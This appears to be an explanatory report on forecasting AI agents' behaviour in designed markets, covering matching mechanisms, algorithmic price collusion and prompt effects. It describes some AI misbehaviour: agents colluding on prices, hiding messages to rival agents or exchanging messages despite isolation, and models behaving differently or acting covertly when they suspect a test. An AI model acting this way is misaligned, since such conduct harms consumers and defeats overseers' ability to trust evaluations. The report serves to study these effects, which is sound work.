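Some markets, such as school admissions, allocate places without prices. Applicants rank the places, and a program assigns them. A matching is *stable* if no participant would rather have no partner and no applicant and place would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* for applicants if an honest ranking is a best response to whatever the others submit. Under a strategy-proof mechanism, the two approaches should give the same forecast, and any dishonest rankings in the simulator are mistakes by the models.

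Hoshino and colleagues registered seven hypotheses before collecting their data. Each trial had five applicants and five places, with GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agents. They described the market as jobs, high schools or nurseries, used five sets of preferences, and ran 100 trials of every combination. All the agents knew everyone's preferences, which makes manipulation as easy as possible.

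As predicted, the mechanisms generally did better than free negotiation. *Deferred acceptance*, in which each place keeps its best applicant until a better one applies, produced stable matchings in at least 86 per cent of trials under every condition. When the program paired agents at random to negotiate in ordinary language, they reached stable matchings in 60 per cent of trials under the best condition. Negotiation worked better when applicants chose whom to approach, and in three conditions it produced stable matchings in 99 or 100 per cent of trials.

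The next table shows how often applicants submitted honest rankings. The efficiency-adjusted version of deferred acceptance overrides some priorities to give applicants better places, but it is no longer strategy-proof. In random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in random order. The human figures come from other researchers' experiments, and the experiments behind the last row used different instructions.

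| Mechanism | Strategy-proof | Honest, models | Honest, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The researchers correctly predicted that models would be more honest than people under deferred acceptance. They also predicted that models would be less honest than people under the efficiency-adjusted version, but the models were more honest there too.

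Another hypothesis, that strategy-proof mechanisms would always produce more honesty than the rest, held only in part. *Top trading cycles*, in which applicants in effect trade their priorities, is strategy-proof, but Gemini's rate of honest rankings under it was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism. GPT-5.2 generally ranked honestly more often under top trading cycles. A particular model may therefore not rank honestly even when honesty is provably the best strategy.

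The models handled simple manipulation better than complicated manipulation. The *Boston mechanism* makes each acceptance final immediately, so an applicant rejected by their first choice may find their second choice already full. The applicant can therefore sometimes do better by listing the second choice first. The models often submitted false rankings here, and usually either gained or lost nothing by doing so. Under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, false rankings often left them worse off. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning switched off, so a model that reasons for longer might manipulate both mechanisms successfully.

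The prompt's description of the setting also affected honesty, which was about 4 percentage points lower for a job market than for schools or nurseries. A search for best strategies cannot predict this effect because the game was the same in each setting.

### Giving agents time to adapt

A deployed model can adapt without retraining if its prompt includes a record of past results. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers this way with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. The workers chose their hours, and another language model set their taxes. After a tax change, the workers took about 120 steps to finish adjusting.

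When the tax setter could change the rates every 8 steps, social welfare reached 62 per cent of the estimated optimum. With 128 steps between changes, it reached 90 per cent, and longer intervals brought no more gain. With short intervals, the tax setter judged each schedule by the behaviour of workers who had not yet adapted to it.

Agents may also respond to a rule that leaves every payoff unchanged. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market in which 25 agents from five model families hired each other for tasks such as data analysis. When the platform told agents which family they were dealing with, trade between families fell sharply, whereas a fixed-behaviour simulation would have forecast no effect. Neither the quality of work nor the agents' wealth improved.

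### High prices without an agreement

Simple learning programs can also reach outcomes that a designer would want to prevent. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that two pricing algorithms could learn to charge high prices without communicating. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) sets out their model. Each firm chooses among 15 prices, each unit costs 1 to make, and firm 1 sells

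q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Without the restriction to 15 prices, two firms that each play a best response charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 per period. If they maximised their joint profit, they would charge 1.92 and earn 0.337 each. Either firm could then earn 0.412 for one period by cutting its price to 1.66. But if the rival responded by charging the competitive price for even one period, the first firm would lose about 0.11, more than it had gained, so the threat of retaliation can keep both prices high.

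The firms used *Q-learning*, which estimates the long-run profit from each price, given the prices both firms charged last time. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one firm cut its price, the other cut too, and prices then recovered.

Critics questioned whether a threat was keeping prices high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction that Calvano and colleagues themselves drew in 2023 between *genuine* collusion, which is sustained by rewards and punishments, and *spurious* collusion, which occurs when the algorithms have merely failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Spurious collusion therefore has high regret, and an owner could profit by installing a better algorithm. Also in 2023, Abada and Lambin attributed seemingly collusive results to poor exploration rather than sophistication.

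The pattern of price cuts and recoveries does not establish that the algorithms' strategies are equilibria or punishment schemes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* cites a demonstration that strategies which are neither can produce the same pattern. A systematic test would have to check every deviation by one firm. Enumerating these deviations is feasible with two prices but not with 15. Measuring regret is easier. If the rival's strategy is frozen and depends only on the last pair of prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and standard methods can compute an exact best response. This shows whether undercutting is profitable, but not why the algorithms failed to undercut.

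Critics also question how likely such collusion is in practice. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) cites findings that Q-learning algorithms stop charging collusive prices outside the setting where they trained, and that more advanced algorithms earn more without colluding. Q-learning is also slow. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) addresses this problem with a more advanced class of algorithms that learned collusive pricing much faster. In some runs, each algorithm's strategy was a best response to the other's, so neither had missed a profitable price cut.

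Language models can also behave collusively in strategic settings, according to work cited in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026). But high prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. In the double-auction study, GPT-5.4 mini traded at an average of $2.33 in the first round, when the competitive price was $2.00. Struski and colleagues point out that such models may miss the competitive price even without colluding. An investigator first needs to know how the models trade when they are not colluding.

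### Would owners choose such algorithms?

An owner chooses which algorithm to install, and that choice is itself a game. Take three algorithms for the two firms above. The first always charges 1.92. The second starts at 1.92 but switches permanently to 1.47 if its rival undercuts it. The third always plays the best response to its rival's current price. The table shows the owner's average profit per period over a long run:

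| Own algorithm | Rival always charges 1.92 | Rival retaliates | Rival undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charges 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.201 |
| Retaliates | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.223 |
| Undercuts | 0.412 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

In one equilibrium both owners choose to retaliate and prices are high, and in another both choose to undercut and prices are competitive. The algorithm that always charges 1.92 is a poor choice if the rival might undercut. Showing that two algorithms can collude is therefore not enough to predict that their owners will install them.

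*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) studied this choice with learning algorithms whose designers pick the settings. The game between designers had a single equilibrium, in which both picked the same settings and prices were only slightly above the competitive level. Highly collusive combinations required the designers to pick different settings, which would be difficult for independent competitors to arrange but might not be for a software supplier serving both firms.

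*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) estimates such games from simulation. Each strategy combines a policy trained in advance, which may be competitive, naively cooperative or robustly collusive, with a rule for adapting during play. The candidates include reinforcement learners and language models, and the firms' costs may differ. The paper measures each strategy's regret against an equilibrium mixture of opponents. This setup is closer to a real market than having two identical algorithms learn together for a very long time, because an owner installs a trained product that must cope with whatever its rivals use.

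*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) explains that regulators face a further difficulty because the law on collusion centers on open communication, while algorithms can coordinate through prices alone. A platform that can estimate the owners' game in advance could instead choose rules that make collusive algorithms unprofitable.

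### Prompts and updates

Owners of language models choose prompts rather than individual actions. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Each player picks from a short list of prompts, and the model turns the chosen prompt into probabilities for the three moves. Two prompts can be in equilibrium because neither player has a better one on the list, even though the resulting moves are not the even mixture that is the equilibrium of the ordinary game. A player who could write a new prompt might still gain, so analysts need to search for missing prompts just as they search for missing strategies in any other payoff table.

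Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that switching a prisoner's dilemma from English to Vietnamese often reversed the models' behaviour. Models with relatively low penalties in one language tended to have higher penalties in the other. An analyst who tests a marketplace only with English prompts could misjudge how it works for people who use other languages.

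Model updates limit how long a forecast remains valid, and a more capable model does not necessarily make a market work better. GPT-5.4 mini achieved higher efficiency than the larger GPT-5.4 in every round of the double auction. Chupilkin warns that an exact rerun of an experiment may give different numbers if the provider has changed the model. The analyst should record each model's version and repeat a small standard set of runs after every update. If payoffs have moved by more than the margin that supports the equilibrium, the analyst must solve the game again.

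### Actions outside the simulator

Neither approach can forecast an action that the simulator lacks, and AI agents may be able to take many such actions. An agent with a web browser might open a second account or hide a message to a rival's agent in a product description. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages during a test.

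The analyst can reduce this gap by giving the deployed models a full, isolated copy of the platform, including its accounts, messages and search tools. If agents find a useful action that the payoff table lacks, the analyst can add it to the simulator and let the strategy search refine it. In the pricing example, the analyst would run the market with and without a message channel and compare the prices.

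### When a model recognises a test

A language model may behave differently if it suspects that the market is not real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) separates two cases that bias results in opposite directions. A model that recognises a simulation may misbehave more than it would in reality, perhaps because the action seems harmless, so a simulated market could exaggerate gaming. A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than usual, which could hide gaming.

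Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took more covert actions after researchers removed the models' reasoning about being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models on robot-control tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, since the episodes may have differed in other ways. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one case a model correctly guessed that it was being tested and took the unsafe action anyway.

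Telling the model that the market is real does not remove its suspicion that it is being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models given such an instruction still put the probability of a test at 15 to 55 per cent. The analyst also cannot rely on models to mention their suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in their internal activity. A developer's report, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), cautions that a model's silence is not evidence that it has failed to notice a test.

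Making simulations more realistic helps keep agents from recognizing them as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated deployments with traditional handcrafted tests, using GPT-5.2. On three measures of test recognition, the rates in simulated deployments were within 2.6 times those in real use, and generally much closer than the rates in handcrafted tests. But some situations may look like tests however realistic the details are. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that models could reasonably be suspicious of high-stakes tasks that nobody gives them yet.

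None of these studies examined a market, so the size and direction of the effect on bids or prices are unknown. An analyst could estimate the effect by running the same market twice, once with realistic records and once with obvious signs of a simulation, and comparing how often agents game the rule. If the results differ, the analyst should give more weight to strategies found by reinforcement learning from scratch inside the simulator. An agent trained this way has learned nothing about tests or deployment, so it has no reason to hide a profitable strategy.
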